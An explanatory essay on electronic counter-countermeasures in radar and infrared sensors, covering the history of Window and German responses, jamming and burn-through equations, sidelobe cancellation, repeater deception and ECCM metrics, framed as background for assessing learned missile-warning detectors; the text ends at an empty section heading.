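# Electronic counter-countermeasures: designing military sensors against deception, and what that offers learned missile-warning detectors

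## Background: detection, deception and the first countermeasures

Electronic counter-countermeasures (ECCM) are the steps that the designers and operators of a military sensor take to keep it working while an enemy tries to blind or mislead it. Electronic countermeasures (ECM) are everything the enemy does to the signals that reach the sensor, such as transmitting radio noise or false echoes, firing flares, or dropping strips of foil. The contest between the two began with radar in the Second World War and later spread to the infrared sensors that guide missiles and warn of them. ECCM is unusual in engineering because everyone in it assumes an intelligent opponent who studies the product and wants it to fail. US military doctrine now calls ECCM electromagnetic protection, though much of the technical literature keeps the older term.

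### How a detector decides

Any detector, whether a radar, an infrared camera or a smoke alarm, reduces what it receives to a measurement and declares a target if that measurement exceeds a threshold. Heat in the receiver's electronics, rain, birds and sunlight on water can raise the measurement when no target is there, and a real target sometimes gives a weak signal. The detector can therefore produce a false alarm, where it declares a target that is not there, or a missed detection, where it fails to declare one that is. If *x* is the measurement and *T* is the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is P(*x* > *T* | no target) and the chance of a miss is P(*x* ≤ *T* | target), where the bar means "given".

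An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed targets. Suppose that noise alone gives measurements scattered around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that a target adds 4. With the threshold at 2, noise crosses it on 2.3 per cent of looks, and a target fails to reach it on 2.3 per cent of looks. At 1,000 looks a second, the sensor would raise about 23 false alarms every second. Raising the threshold to 5 cuts false alarms to about one an hour, but the detector then misses the target on 84 per cent of looks. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the engineer has to separate the two bell curves further, with a stronger transmitter, a quieter receiver or a different measurement. If the target added 8 instead of 4, a threshold of 5 would still give about one false alarm an hour but would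 miss the target on only about 0.1 per cent of looks.

British bomber crews encountered both errors in the spring of 1943, with two forerunners of the modern missile approach warner (a sensor on an aircraft that detects a missile fired at that aircraft). Monica was a radar in the bomber's tail that sent bleeps through the intercom when anything approached from behind. The Government of Canada's *The Bomber War*, part of the official history of the Canadian air force, explains that some crews became more nervous with Monica than they had been without it, because it could not distinguish a German fighter from another British bomber and bleeped constantly in a dense stream of bombers.

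Boozer, a receiver tuned to German radar, responded only to real German transmissions. In one sense it never gave a false alarm, but it could tell crews only that a radar was on, not whether someone was attacking them. The ground radars that directed anti-aircraft guns used the same band as the fighters' radars, so Boozer could sound continuously wherever those ground radars were operating. It also gave no warning of a fighter that had no radar or was not using it, and on the night of 3–4 July 1943 the Germans sent up single-engined fighters without radar in large numbers.

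### Jamming, deception and decoys

In the worked example, nature supplied both bell curves. ECM starts when an enemy gets hold of one of them.

Jamming raises the noise level, which hides real targets. If the detection threshold stays fixed, the noise also fills the screen with false alarms. Designers therefore built radars that reduce their own sensitivity as the noise rises, a technique called constant false alarm rate. Naval Gazing's *Electronic Warfare Part 3* (2018), a survey of ECCM on a naval-history blog, covers it briefly. The technique keeps the screen readable, but the radar misses more targets, starting with those that return the weakest echoes.

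Deception gives the sensor a signal that it mistakes for a real target, or for a target in the wrong place. A decoy does this with a physical object that an aircraft releases, such as a flare or a strip of foil. The threshold does not help here, because a good false target produces measurements from the middle of the real targets' bell curve. Any threshold that lets the real targets through also lets the false one through. The designer has to find a second measurement on which the two differ, and much of ECCM consists of looking for it.

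Jamming and deception overlap in practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Countermeasures*, a chapter from a US Navy textbook, lists foil under both, because a long corridor of it hides whatever flies inside, while scattered bundles pass for aircraft. According to the chapter, ECM need not stop a radar from tracking altogether, since a few seconds of doubt for whoever must decide can be enough to let a weapon through. The chapter also describes a third branch of electronic warfare, electronic support measures, which means listening to the enemy's transmissions and working out what equipment produced them. The other two branches can achieve little without that knowledge. Boozer existed only because a Royal Air Force crew had flown a Wellington bomber as bait in December 1942 and radioed home the details of the radar on the German night fighter that attacked them.

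### Window

British foil strips, codenamed "Window", set the pattern for later practice. Churchill, in *The Hinge of Fate* (serialised in 1950), traces the idea to 1937, when the physicist Frederick Lindemann prompted him to put it to the Air Defence Research Committee. The experts had doubts, and nobody tested it until early 1942. According to the Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil*, strips half as long as the radar's wavelength respond to it most strongly, so they return far more energy than their size would suggest. Paper with metal on one side, like chocolate wrapping, was good enough. A bundle weighing a few pounds fluttered down as a cloud several yards across and gave an echo almost exactly like a bomber's.

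The bomber crews wanted to use Window at once, but Fighter Command wanted it kept secret at least until Britain had a countermeasure, because anything so cheap was easy to copy and British radar was just as vulnerable to it. On 22 June 1943 Churchill called the heads of both commands together. His experts expected Window to cut bomber losses by more than a third, and the German bomber force was in decline, so Britain stood to gain more than it risked. The meeting approved Window for use as soon as the Germans could no longer harm the operations in Sicily by copying it, and gave the highest priority to countermeasures for Britain's own radars.

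Germany had been keeping the same secret. Its engineers had tested the foil since 1941, according to *Düppel considerations*, a note on the German codename, and the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* says Germany held back for the same reason as Britain. Churchill writes that Hermann Göring, head of the Luftwaffe, had the papers impounded and forbade any mention of the subject. A popular account from HistoryNet adds that Göring also banned work on a counter to the foil. Churchill does not mention that order, but it fits how unready the German radars proved to be. If it is right, both governments had the same fear, but the British used the delay to work on a counter while the Germans relied on the enemy not having the idea.

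On the night of 24–25 July 1943 Bomber Command sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg, dropped Window for the first time and lost 12 of them, or 1.5 per cent. The raid summary *Hamburg* and HISTORY.com's *Operation Gomorrah is launched* both give these figures. Losses were usually much higher. In June, the Government of Canada history reports, the command lost 5.4 per cent of the aircraft it sent on major raids and 4.3 per cent on all night operations. At those rates, a force of 791 would have lost between 34 and 43 aircraft. The comparison overstates Window's effect a little, since many of the major raids that month went to the Ruhr, where the German defences were strongest. But Hamburg was also well defended, and NZETC's *New Zealanders with the Royal Air Force (Vol. II)*, another official history, ranks it among the most heavily guarded areas outside the Ruhr.

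On the ground, the system for directing fighters and guns broke down. German controllers told their pilots that they could not help them, searchlights wandered about the sky, and gunners gave up aiming by radar and filled the air with shells. One radar station, on the island of Heligoland, had the equivalent of 11,000 bombers on its screens. Its crew's report, which the History Learning Site quotes, complained of "so many point-targets looking like aircraft, either stationary or slow moving". The crew knew this was a deception and had noticed that the false targets moved too slowly, but they still could not pick out the real bombers in time.

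### The German response, and the pattern

The first German response did not rely on radar. Under a tactic known as Wild Boar, which Major Hajo Herrmann had begun trying out some weeks before Hamburg, fighter pilots gathered over the target city and searched by eye for bombers against the glow of the fires. Controllers stopped steering each fighter to one bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on the height and heading of the whole bomber stream, as the bomber commander Arthur Harris later described in a passage reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*.

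Bomber losses rose again soon after the first Hamburg raid. By NZETC's count, Bomber Command lost 87 aircraft from 3,095 sorties in the four big raids on the city. The loss rate for the last three was 3.3 per cent, double that of the first night, though violent thunderstorms on the last night may explain some of the rise. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* reports that on 31 August, five weeks after the first Hamburg raid, Bomber Command sent 622 aircraft to Berlin and lost 47, or 7.6 per cent. It lost 6.3 per cent in another raid on Berlin on 3–4 September. Churchill's claim that losses never returned to their level before Window can only hold as an average over many raids. Berlin was a long flight into strong defences, and the foil still gave some protection, since the bombers that strayed outside its cover suffered most. But within weeks the Germans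 had another way of finding bombers, which the foil did not block.

Würzlaus, a modification to the Würzburg radars that directed guns and fighters, distinguished bombers from foil by their speed, which foil cannot imitate. An echo from something moving towards a radar comes back at a slightly higher frequency than the radar sent out (the Doppler effect). The shift is 2*v*/*λ*, where *v* is the speed along the line to the radar and *λ* is the wavelength. At the Würzburg's wavelength of about half a metre, a bomber coming straight in at 100 metres a second shifts the echo by roughly 400 hertz, while foil drifting at 3 metres a second shifts it by about 12. According to Naval Gazing, Würzlaus screened out any echo moving at less than 13 miles an hour relative to the radar, which removed the false bombers. Deception forces a designer to find a second measurement, and here it was speed. A companion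 device, Nürnberg, added another by letting the operator listen to the echo, in which a bomber's propellers made a rustling sound and a cloud of foil made none.

Würzlaus also had weaknesses, which follow from the same formula. An aircraft flying across the line of sight has almost no speed along it, so it vanished from the screen with the foil. A wind of more than 13 miles an hour could push the foil's speed over the limit and bring the clutter back. Churchill remarks that the echo of an aircraft at hundreds of miles an hour could in principle be distinguished from that of drifting strips, but that Window relied on the defenders having only minutes to do so.

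As Fighter Command had feared, the Germans copied the foil, dropping it over England in the winter and spring of 1943–44. By then their bomber force was too weak to benefit much. A similar exchange had already taken place at sea, where British aircraft used radar to hunt surfaced U-boats. In the autumn of 1942 the Germans began fitting U-boats with receivers that detected the radar and gave them time to dive. The British then adapted a different radar, H2S, to hunt them. Each side designed against the other's last move, and each fix worked until the opponent understood it. Performance against the foil of July 1943 was therefore a poor guide to performance against later countermeasures.

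### Learned detectors and the grounds for trusting them

An engineer chose the rule in Würzlaus and could write it down, whereas a machine-learning procedure fits a learned detector's decision rule to data. The detector's builders collect many recordings, label each one (missile or no missile, say), and let the procedure adjust a model's internal settings, often millions of them, until its scores separate the two labels well. Someone must still choose the threshold score at which the alarm sounds, and the trade-off between false alarms and misses is the same as before. But it is harder to predict when a learned rule will fail. The designers of Würzlaus could work out by hand that a crossing aircraft or a stiff wind would defeat it. A learned rule uses whatever happened to distinguish the examples, which may be the physics of a missile or an accident of where the team pointed its cameras.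 If the recordings contain only past decoys, the fitting gives no particular reason to expect the detector to work against new ones.

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will do what is claimed of it. It differs from performance, because a detector may be excellent while nobody outside the team that built it has good reason to believe so. Sound evidence can also support the wrong claim. For example, Boozer's makers could have proved that it picked up German radar, and its crews would have been no better warned.

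Functional safety is the civilian engineering discipline that keeps the risk from malfunctioning equipment below a stated level. Its practitioners ask how systems such as railway signals, car brakes and chemical plant shutdown systems might fail, whether through a worn part or a mistake in the specification, design or software. The German radars at Hamburg didn't need to malfunction to be deceived. They measured real echoes from metal foil, and the danger came from the people who had cut the foil to suit the radars. A safety engineer might reply that the specification was at fault for leaving out the foil, and much of the dispute is about whether that reply is good enough.

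Does military practice, which developed around deception, or civil practice, which developed around malfunction, give better grounds for trusting a missile-warning detector that learned its rule from data? The question is hard to settle for missile warning. An aircraft's warning system has only seconds to be right, and in strategic missile warning, where satellites and radars watch for an attack on a whole country, a false alarm could do as much harm as a miss. In both cases, someone may be trying to cause the error.

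## How radar resists jamming and false targets

A pulsed radar sends out a short burst of radio energy and calculates a target's distance from the time the echo takes to return. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond and must go out and back, so each microsecond of delay corresponds to 150 metres of range. The burst weakens as it spreads towards the target, and the echo weakens again as it returns. A jammer has an advantage because its signal travels only one way.

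### Noise jamming and burn-through

*Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation* (Masters, 1981), a textbook for the US Naval Test Pilot School, expresses this advantage as the jam-to-signal ratio, which is the jamming power at the radar's receiver divided by the power of the echo. For an aircraft that carries its own jammer, deriving the ratio takes only a few lines of algebra.

Suppose the radar transmits a power *P*ₜ through an antenna of gain *G*. The gain is the factor by which the antenna concentrates power in its beam, compared with an antenna that radiates equally in all directions. At distance *R* the power has spread over a sphere of area 4π*R*². The target's radar cross-section *σ* is the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo, and the echo spreads over a second sphere on the way back. Its strength per square metre at the radar is therefore

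S = PₜGσ / (4πR²)²

The jammer radiates a power *P*ⱼ through an antenna of gain *G*ⱼ, and its noise spreads over one sphere only. The noise covers a band of frequencies *B*ⱼ, usually wider than the band *B*ᵣ that the receiver accepts, and whatever falls outside the receiver's band goes to waste. The useful jamming is

J = PⱼGⱼBᵣ / (4πR²Bⱼ)

Dividing one by the other gives

J/S = 4πR²PⱼGⱼBᵣ / (PₜGσBⱼ)

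The *R*² on the top line means that the jammer does best at long range. As the aircraft flies in, the jamming grows as 1/*R*² but the echo grows as 1/*R*⁴, so at some distance the echo catches up. Engineers call this distance the burn-through range. If the radar can tolerate a jam-to-signal ratio of 1, setting J/S to 1 and solving for *R* gives

R = √[PₜGσBⱼ / (4πPⱼGⱼBᵣ)]

In an invented example, a radar has a transmitter power of 1 megawatt and an antenna gain of 35 decibels, a factor of about 3,200. The aircraft has a cross-section of 5 square metres, its jammer's power multiplied by its antenna gain (*P*ⱼ*G*ⱼ) is 1 kilowatt, and the noise covers 100 times the receiver's band. These values give a burn-through range of about 11 km. At 100 km the jamming would be about 80 times as strong as the echo, although the radar's transmitter power is a thousand times *P*ⱼ*G*ⱼ. Raising the radar's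 power is an inefficient remedy, because the burn-through range grows only as the square root of that power. Doubling it to 2 megawatts would extend the range from 11 km to 16 km.

Such a figure can vary even for a single radar. According to the Federation of American Scientists chapter, an aircraft's cross-section can vary by a factor of 1,000 with the angle at which the radar views it. By the square-root rule, that alone changes the burn-through range by a factor of about 32. The range also depends on the condition of the radar set and the circuits in use. RF Cafe, an electronics reference site, adds that different jamming techniques may need different ratios against the same radar, and that too strong a signal can trigger special anti-jamming modes in some radars.

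Noise also reveals the jammer's direction. When the antenna points at the jammer, the noise appears at every range as a bright line, or strobe, across the screen, so the operator has a bearing but no distance. Two radars some way apart can locate the jammer where their bearings cross. Masters also lists missiles that home on the jamming.

### Making the jammer spread its power

The easiest term for the radar designer to change in the jam-to-signal equation is *B*ⱼ, the bandwidth of the jammer's noise. A spot jammer concentrates its power on one radar's frequency, which is efficient as long as the radar stays on that frequency. A frequency-agile radar retunes, sometimes on every pulse, so the jammer must either follow it or cover the whole band in which the next pulse might fall. If agility forces the aircraft in the example to spread its noise over ten times the band, the radar's burn-through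 range increases from 11 km to 35 km with no extra radar power. To offset this, the aircraft would need a jammer ten times as powerful, and it has little room for one.

A whole air defence network can do the same by putting its radars on widely separated frequencies. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, wrote in a history of its countermeasures programmes that its bomber defences' limited ability to work through heavy ECM was a major deficiency in the forces planned for 1964–1973. The remedies it describes include a family of frequency-diversity radars and a separate ECCM programme for the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, the radars that watched for a missile attack on North America.

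The value of frequency agility depends on the jammer. ElAyadi and Ibrahim (1999), in *A Global Approach to Objective Evaluation and Comparison of Potential Performances*, calculated it for three kinds, including barrage and responsive jammers. Against a barrage jammer, which covers the whole band with noise, a radar with *n* usable frequencies scores *n*, because the jammer has to spread its power across all of them. A responsive jammer measures each new frequency and retunes to it. If retuning takes a fraction *f* of the time the radar holds a frequency, the jammer has to use barrage noise for that fraction and can concentrate its power for the rest, so the radar's score falls to *nf* + (1 − *f*). With ten frequencies and a jammer that retunes in a tenth of the holding time, the score is 1.9.

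The third opponent records the radar until its sequence of frequencies repeats, then predicts the rest. If the sequence takes a minute and the mission lasts an hour, a radar with ten frequencies scores 1.15, barely better than a radar with one. The radar's hardware is the same in all three cases.

Changing frequency on every pulse leaves a responsive jammer the least time to react, but it makes speed harder to measure. A radar that measures the Doppler shift of an echo must compare pulses sent on a very stable frequency. Designers therefore often change frequency between groups of pulses instead, which gives the jammer some more time to react within each group.

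### Thresholds that follow the noise

Under noise jamming, constant-false-alarm-rate receivers trade false alarms for missed targets, and a short calculation shows the rate of exchange.

A radar receiver typically measures the amplitude of whatever comes in. For pure noise, the chance that the amplitude exceeds a threshold *T* is

P_FA = exp(−T²/2σₙ²)

where *σ*ₙ² is the noise power (nothing to do with the cross-section *σ*). To hold the false-alarm probability at one in a million, the designer sets *T* so that the quantity *T*²/2*σ*ₙ² is 13.8. A receiver that makes a million decisions a second will then raise about one false alarm a second. If a jammer doubles the noise power and the threshold stays where it was, the exponent halves to 6.9 and the probability rises to one in a thousand. The same receiver now raises a thousand false alarms a second. At ten times the noise, a quarter of all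 its decisions would be false alarms.

A constant-false-alarm-rate receiver avoids this by continually estimating the noise, commonly from the signal at ranges just short of and just beyond the one under test, and setting the threshold at a fixed multiple of the estimate. When the noise power doubles, *T*² also doubles, so the false-alarm probability stays at one in a million.

The cost falls on detection. An aircraft's echo fluctuates as the aircraft turns and vibrates, and for one standard model of such a target the probability of detection on a single look is

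P_D = P_FA^(1/(1 + SNR))

where SNR is the ratio of average echo power to noise power. With an SNR of 20 and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, the radar detects the target on 52 per cent of looks. Doubling the noise halves the SNR to 10, and the figure falls to 28 per cent. With a fixed threshold, detection would have held at about 53 per cent, though the false alarms would have buried it. At ten times the original noise, the adaptive receiver detects the target on only 1 per cent of looks.

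According to the Federation of American Scientists chapter, the technique can have the same effect as turning the receiver off when jamming is severe. Still, it keeps false targets from overloading the computers behind the radar, and when jamming comes from only a few directions, the radar works normally in the others. It also makes the failure harder to notice. A screen full of false alarms shows that something is wrong, but a clean screen can mean either that the sky is empty or that the threshold has risen above every echo. Operators can't tell which from the screen unless the designers also display how far the threshold has risen.

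### Jamming through the sidelobes

No antenna puts all its power into one beam. Around the main beam lie weaker ones, called sidelobes, through which the antenna also receives. An aircraft that stays out of range of the defences can jam through them on behalf of others flying in. For this stand-off case, let *D* be the distance to the jammer and *G*ₛ the radar antenna's gain in the jammer's direction. The ratio becomes

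J/S = 4πR⁴PⱼGⱼGₛBᵣ / (PₜG²σD²Bⱼ)

Suppose a large aircraft 100 km away carries a 100-kilowatt jammer, a hundred times as powerful as the one in the earlier example, and the radar, target and noise bandwidth are unchanged. If the jammer is in the main beam, directly behind the target, the radar detects the target only within about 11 km. If the jammer is in a sidelobe with a thousandth of the main beam's gain, the radar detects the target within about 60 km. A stand-off jammer can therefore protect aircraft fairly well in a narrow lane, but its protection across the rest of the sky depends on how much noise enters the radar through the sidelobes.

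Careful antenna design can lower the sidelobes, but for an antenna of a given size this widens the main beam, which then admits jamming from more directions. Very low sidelobes require extremely precise construction. Designers also add a second, smaller antenna and use it in one of two ways.

The first, sidelobe blanking, works by comparison. The extra antenna, often called a guard antenna, receives about equally from all directions. Its gain is higher than that of any sidelobe but much lower than that of the main beam. Say the main beam has a gain of 3,200, the sidelobes 3 and the guard antenna 10. An echo that arrives through the main beam is 320 times as strong in the main receiver as in the guard receiver, and the radar keeps it. A false pulse that arrives through a sidelobe is about three times as strong in the guard receiver, and the radar blanks its output at that instant. Circuits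 make the comparison for every pulse and every step of range. (Masters files this arrangement under sidelobe cancellation, a name that other textbooks keep for the method described next.)

Blanking works well against short false pulses, since the radar loses only the instants at which they arrive. It works badly against continuous noise. With the gains above, noise about 450 times as strong as a real echo would make the guard receiver's signal the larger of the two, even while the echo was coming in through the main beam. The radar would then blank the echo too, and would keep blanking for as long as the noise lasted.

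For continuous noise the radar subtracts instead. P. Howells and S. Applebaum invented the sidelobe canceller, which uses the guard antenna as a sample of the jamming. If *e* is the echo and *j* the jamming, the main receiver's output is *e* + *aj*, where *a* depends on the sidelobe, and the guard receiver's output is *bj* plus a negligible amount of echo. The canceller multiplies the guard signal by an adjustable weight *w* and subtracts it:

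output = e + (a − wb)j

If *w* equals *a*/*b*, the jamming disappears and the echo remains. Nobody knows *a* or *b* in advance, because they change as the antenna turns and the jammer moves, so the circuit keeps adjusting the strength and timing of the guard signal to minimise the power left over. The echo is too weak and brief to affect this adjustment much. In effect, the radar creates a blind spot in its antenna pattern in the jammer's direction. Removing 99 per cent of the noise power in the stand-off example would extend the burn-through range from 60 km to nearly 190 km, although the receiver's own noise might well limit the range to less than that.

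Each blind spot needs its own guard antenna, so a radar with three guard antennas can cancel three jammers but not a fourth. The main and guard antennas must also receive nearly identical copies of the noise, because any difference between the copies stays in the output. The method cannot remove a jammer in the main beam alongside the target, because a blind spot there would remove the target as well.

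### Repeaters and range-gate pull-off

According to Masters, electronic warfare began with noise and moved to deception as jammer designers grew more skilled. It then moved back towards noise as ECCM improved, because noise is so hard to counter. Deception still has large advantages for an aircraft short of space. A noise jammer has to transmit continuously at a power equal to the peak of the pulses it imitates or hides, while a deception jammer transmits only in pulses, like the radar. If those pulses last a microsecond and come a thousand times a second, the deception jammer is on for a thousandth of the time. It can also work without the radar's operators noticing, whereas noise jamming is obvious to them.

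The usual tool is a repeater, which receives the radar's pulse, amplifies it and sends it back, perhaps late or slightly altered. Masters's equations for the repeater have an awkward consequence for radar designers. The jamming power is proportional to the radar power that reaches the aircraft, so the signal makes a two-way trip, just as the echo does, and *R* cancels out. If the repeater amplifies by a factor *G*ₑ and uses antennas of gain *G*ⱼ in both directions, then at a radar wavelength *λ* the ratio is

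J/S = GₑGⱼ²λ² / (4πσ)

The radar's transmitter power and antenna gain also cancel out. A stronger radar gives the repeater a stronger signal to amplify, and flying closer does not strengthen the echo relative to the repeater's signal. Once the repeater's amplifier reaches its maximum output, the ordinary burn-through rule applies again.

Masters wrote in 1981 that a jammer could hardly achieve coherence, which means matching the precise wave-to-wave timing of the radar's signal. Digital radio-frequency memory has since removed much of that difficulty. It samples the incoming pulse, stores the samples as numbers and plays them back after any chosen delay, and a processor can also shift the frequency. The copy keeps the radar's modulation without anyone having to analyse it.

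Range-gate pull-off is the standard use of such a copy against a radar that is tracking an aircraft automatically. To exclude clutter and other targets, the tracking radar accepts echoes only during a brief interval around the time at which it expects the next one. This interval is the range gate, and the tracking circuit keeps shifting it to stay centred on the echo. The deception then runs as follows:

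1. The repeater returns each pulse at once, so that its copy lies on top of the real echo. The copy is stronger, and the receiver automatically turns down its sensitivity to suit.
2. The repeater delays each copy slightly more than the last. The gate follows the stronger signal, so the range it reports drifts away from the aircraft. A delay of 10 microseconds puts the false target 1.5 km behind the real one.
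3. The repeater stops transmitting. The gate now surrounds empty air, and the radar has to search for the aircraft again.

Velocity-gate pull-off does the same thing with the Doppler frequency. A missile already in flight may not have time for the new search.

All this depends on the enemy receiving the radar's signal, and Farina's *Electronic Counter-Countermeasures*, a chapter of the standard radar handbook, puts avoiding interception first among the designer's strategies. But ElAyadi and Ibrahim show that, for the same average power, spreading a pulse's energy over a longer time makes a radar both harder to intercept and easier for a repeater to deceive.

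### Replies to the repeater

The simplest defence against range-gate pull-off is to track the front edge of the echo and ignore its peak. A repeater's electronics take time to pass a signal through, so its copy always starts slightly late. A delay of a tenth of a microsecond leaves the first 15 metres of the real echo uncovered, and a leading-edge tracker locks on to that part. Masters explains that a jammer can counter this with a cover pulse. It times the radar's pulses, predicts when the next will arrive and begins transmitting before the real echo forms, so that the front edge is false too.

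A jammer can predict a radar's next pulse only if the pulses follow a pattern, so the designer varies the interval between them. The jammer can then respond to each pulse only after it arrives, and the leading-edge tracker works again. Changing the frequency from pulse to pulse has a similar effect, because a copy of the last pulse is then on the wrong frequency for the next. A repeater can still copy each new pulse after it arrives and send back late copies, which appear as false targets beyond the aircraft. Neither method helps if the jammer flies well ahead of the aircraft it protects, because a copy sent from there can reach the radar before the real echo.

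A jammer may also be able to predict the sequence of pulse intervals. Masters distinguishes radars that switch between a few intervals on a fixed programme, those that alternate between two, and those that jump among many in an apparently random order. ElAyadi and Ibrahim describe a jammer that measures the interval between the last two pulses and aims a burst of noise at the moment when the next is due. It will often succeed if the radar repeats an interval several times before changing it.

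A repeater can falsify direction as well as range. Older tracking radars found a target's bearing by swinging the beam around it and noting where the echo was strongest, which takes several pulses. A repeater could upset the measurement by sending stronger copies when the beam pointed away from the aircraft. Monopulse radars remove the opening by measuring direction from a single pulse, which they receive in two or more overlapping beams at once. If the strengths in two beams are *A* and *B*, one simple version computes

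(A − B) / (A + B)

A monopulse radar finds a target's bearing by receiving each pulse in two beams at once and dividing the difference between the two signal strengths by their sum. Strengths of 6 and 4 give 0.2, and so do strengths of 12 and 8. A repeater on the aircraft therefore can't shift the measured bearing by changing the strength of its signal. It may even help the radar track the aircraft, because its signal acts as a beacon.

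To disrupt a monopulse radar's angle tracking, an enemy generally needs to send signals from at least two separate points or exploit a flaw in the radar's antenna or tuning. The cross-eye method uses two repeaters some distance apart, for instance at the wingtips, to distort the shape of the arriving wave so that it seems to come from elsewhere. Masters's chapter on countermeasures presents cross-eye as effective against radars of this kind, but his chapter on ECCM calls it only marginally effective against monopulse. Both assessments may be fair, since the method depends heavily on the distance between the sources and on how accurately they stay in step. At the least, the enemy needs a second transmitter and considerable precision.

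The radar can also compare two measurements of a target's approach speed, one from the Doppler shift of the echo and the other from the change in measured range over time. Suppose an aircraft approaches at 250 metres a second while its repeater makes a false target fall behind it at 300 metres a second. The range measurements show a target receding at 50 metres a second, but if the repeater has only delayed the pulses, the Doppler shift still indicates a target approaching at 250. A real aircraft cannot do both, so the radar can reject the target.

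A better repeater shifts the frequency to match the changing delay, which is fairly straightforward with a digital memory. The check then catches only careless deception, but it still restricts the enemy, who must keep delay and frequency consistent and can fake only motions that a real aircraft could perform.

A tracker can restrict false targets further by rejecting physically impossible accelerations. If it rejects anything above ten times the acceleration of gravity, a false target that starts on top of a steadily flying aircraft needs at least 4.5 seconds to get a kilometre away, by *d* = ½*at*². Without the limit, the move could take a fraction of a second. The designer cannot set the limit much lower, because the radar would then drop real aircraft that turn hard.

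Both textbooks rate a human operator above any of these circuits. Someone watching the screen can see the false echo move away from the real one and track the real one by hand, though less smoothly than the automatic tracker would. The Federation of American Scientists chapter adds a more general reason, that an automatic processor can deal only with jamming its designers knew about beforehand. The same objection applies to neural networks trained to recognise known kinds of jamming, whereas people can adapt to interference they have never met. But the radar crew on Heligoland recognised Window as a trick and still could not find the bombers in time, so recognition alone is not enough if the false targets are numerous or the engagement lasts only seconds.

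### Putting a number on resistance

With so many techniques on offer, buyers and designers wanted a way to compare them. Stephen Johnston proposed one in "ECCM Improvement Factors (EIF)", an article that Reedy, in *Radar ECCM Considerations and Techniques*, dates to May–June 1974. Johnston was at the US Army Missile Research and Development Command when he published a survey of the field, *Radar Electronic Counter-Countermeasures* (1978). As ElAyadi and Ibrahim give the definition, the improvement factor is the jamming needed to produce a chosen effect on the radar with the technique in use, divided by the jamming needed to produce the same effect without it, in decibels:

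EIF = 10 log₁₀(J with ECCM / J without ECCM)

If frequency agility makes the enemy use ten times the power, its factor is 10 decibels. A canceller that removes 99 per cent of sidelobe noise has a factor of 20 decibels. The definition is clear and lets an engineer compare very different devices on one scale. It also saves a lot of computation, because the analyst can use the factor in a calculation without modelling the device in detail.

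The improvement factor depends on the jammer as well as the technique. Converted to decibels, ElAyadi and Ibrahim's scores for a ten-frequency radar are 10 against a barrage jammer, 2.8 against a responsive jammer and 0.6 against a jammer that has recorded the frequency sequence. Similarly, leading-edge tracking may have an excellent factor against ordinary pull-off but almost none once the enemy adds a cover pulse.

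The "chosen effect" matters too. Masters notes that jamming effectiveness can mean a lower chance of detection, larger tracking errors or a wider miss by a missile, depending on the system under attack. A device may do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Even for the same effect, equal factors can increase range by different amounts. Ten decibels multiplies the burn-through range by 3.2 against a jammer on the target but only by 1.8 against a stand-off jammer, because range grows with the square root of the factor in the first case and the fourth root in the second. Johnston distrusted burn-through range, the usual measure, and a contents list at the bookseller TextbookRush includes another of his 1974 articles, "Burnthrough Range, An Overrated Parameter".

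The improvement factors for separate devices also don't add up to a rating for the whole radar. ElAyadi and Ibrahim point out that transmitter power and antenna gain strongly affect how well a radar resists jamming, but they have no improvement factor because nobody counts them as ECCM devices. Modern designs build much of the resistance into ordinary parts of the radar, so an engineer cannot switch it off to measure the difference. Some techniques also conflict with each other, such as changing frequency from pulse to pulse and measuring Doppler shift.

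In 1985 an engineer named Nengjing proposed formulas for rating a whole radar. Johnston welcomed the idea of comparing complete radars but raised many objections, including errors in some of the formulas. ElAyadi and Ibrahim tried to repair the formulas, and they thought some of Johnston's objections came from a bias towards the older method, which computes a radar's range under each jamming condition in turn. Their version also has a serious weakness, because it scores frequency agility by treating the three opponents as equally likely and averaging the results. For the ten-frequency radar, the average is about 4.4, leaving aside a separate multiplier for pulse-to-pulse changes, but an enemy who knows the radar will bring the jammer that holds the score to 1.15, if he can build it.

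Testing complete radars against real or simulated jammers avoids the formulas. But ElAyadi and Ibrahim warn that the results always depend on the scenario, and that running enough scenarios to reach a reliable conclusion often costs more than the buyer or maker can afford.

### Making imitation expensive

The Federation of American Scientists chapter defines ECCM by a more modest aim, making effective electronic warfare prohibitively expensive for the enemy. *Bistatic Radar*, a textbook on radars with separate transmitting and receiving sites, adds that if the designer cannot make every countermeasure too expensive, all of them should at least cost about the same, so that no cheap one remains. This is a better target than a high average score because an enemy will look for the weakest point.

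Some defences against jamming last longer than others. Coherence was hard for a jammer to achieve in 1981, but electronics have since improved. A secret frequency sequence protects the radar only until someone records it. Physical requirements are harder to overcome. More jamming power means more weight on an aircraft, false signals from two directions need two sources, and no improvement in circuitry will let a repeater answer an unpredictable pulse before it arrives. Where possible, designers do better to base the radar's decision on something the deceiver would have to reproduce physically than on a signal detail that a better memory could copy.

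How hard a feature is to imitate also depends on the target. Doppler radar can separate foil from a bomber by speed, but according to the chapter this test is nearly useless for a ship, which moves too slowly to be easily distinguished from the cloud of foil beside it. Foil therefore remained a good defence for ships long after radars could reject it around aircraft.

The chapter's clearest example of a signal that is hard to fake comes from naval mines. Some mines detonate in response to a ship's sound and others to its magnetic field. Navies found ways to set off both from a safe distance, using towed noisemakers and cables carrying electric current. The pressure mine, in use by 1944, responds to the drop in water pressure beneath a moving hull. To imitate that, a minesweeper would have to displace as much water as a ship does, and when the chapter was written nobody had found a practical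 way to do it short of sending a ship. Small vessels could protect themselves by moving slowly enough to reduce the pressure change, but large ones might lose steering before they were slow enough. Although the pressure drop was hard for an enemy to fake, waves and swell also change the pressure, so the mine's designers usually had to combine the pressure trigger with another.

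## How infrared missile seekers learned to reject flares

A jet engine's heat is much easier to imitate than the pressure drop beneath a ship. *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures* (White, 2012), a US Navy course text, describes the Navy's most common decoy as a tube less than six inches long. A flare of about that size can outshine a large aircraft at the wavelengths a heat-seeking missile uses, and early missiles followed the brighter source. Designers needed a second measurement to tell flares from aircraft, just as radar designers had needed one to tell foil from aircraft.

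### From the spinning reticle to the imaging array

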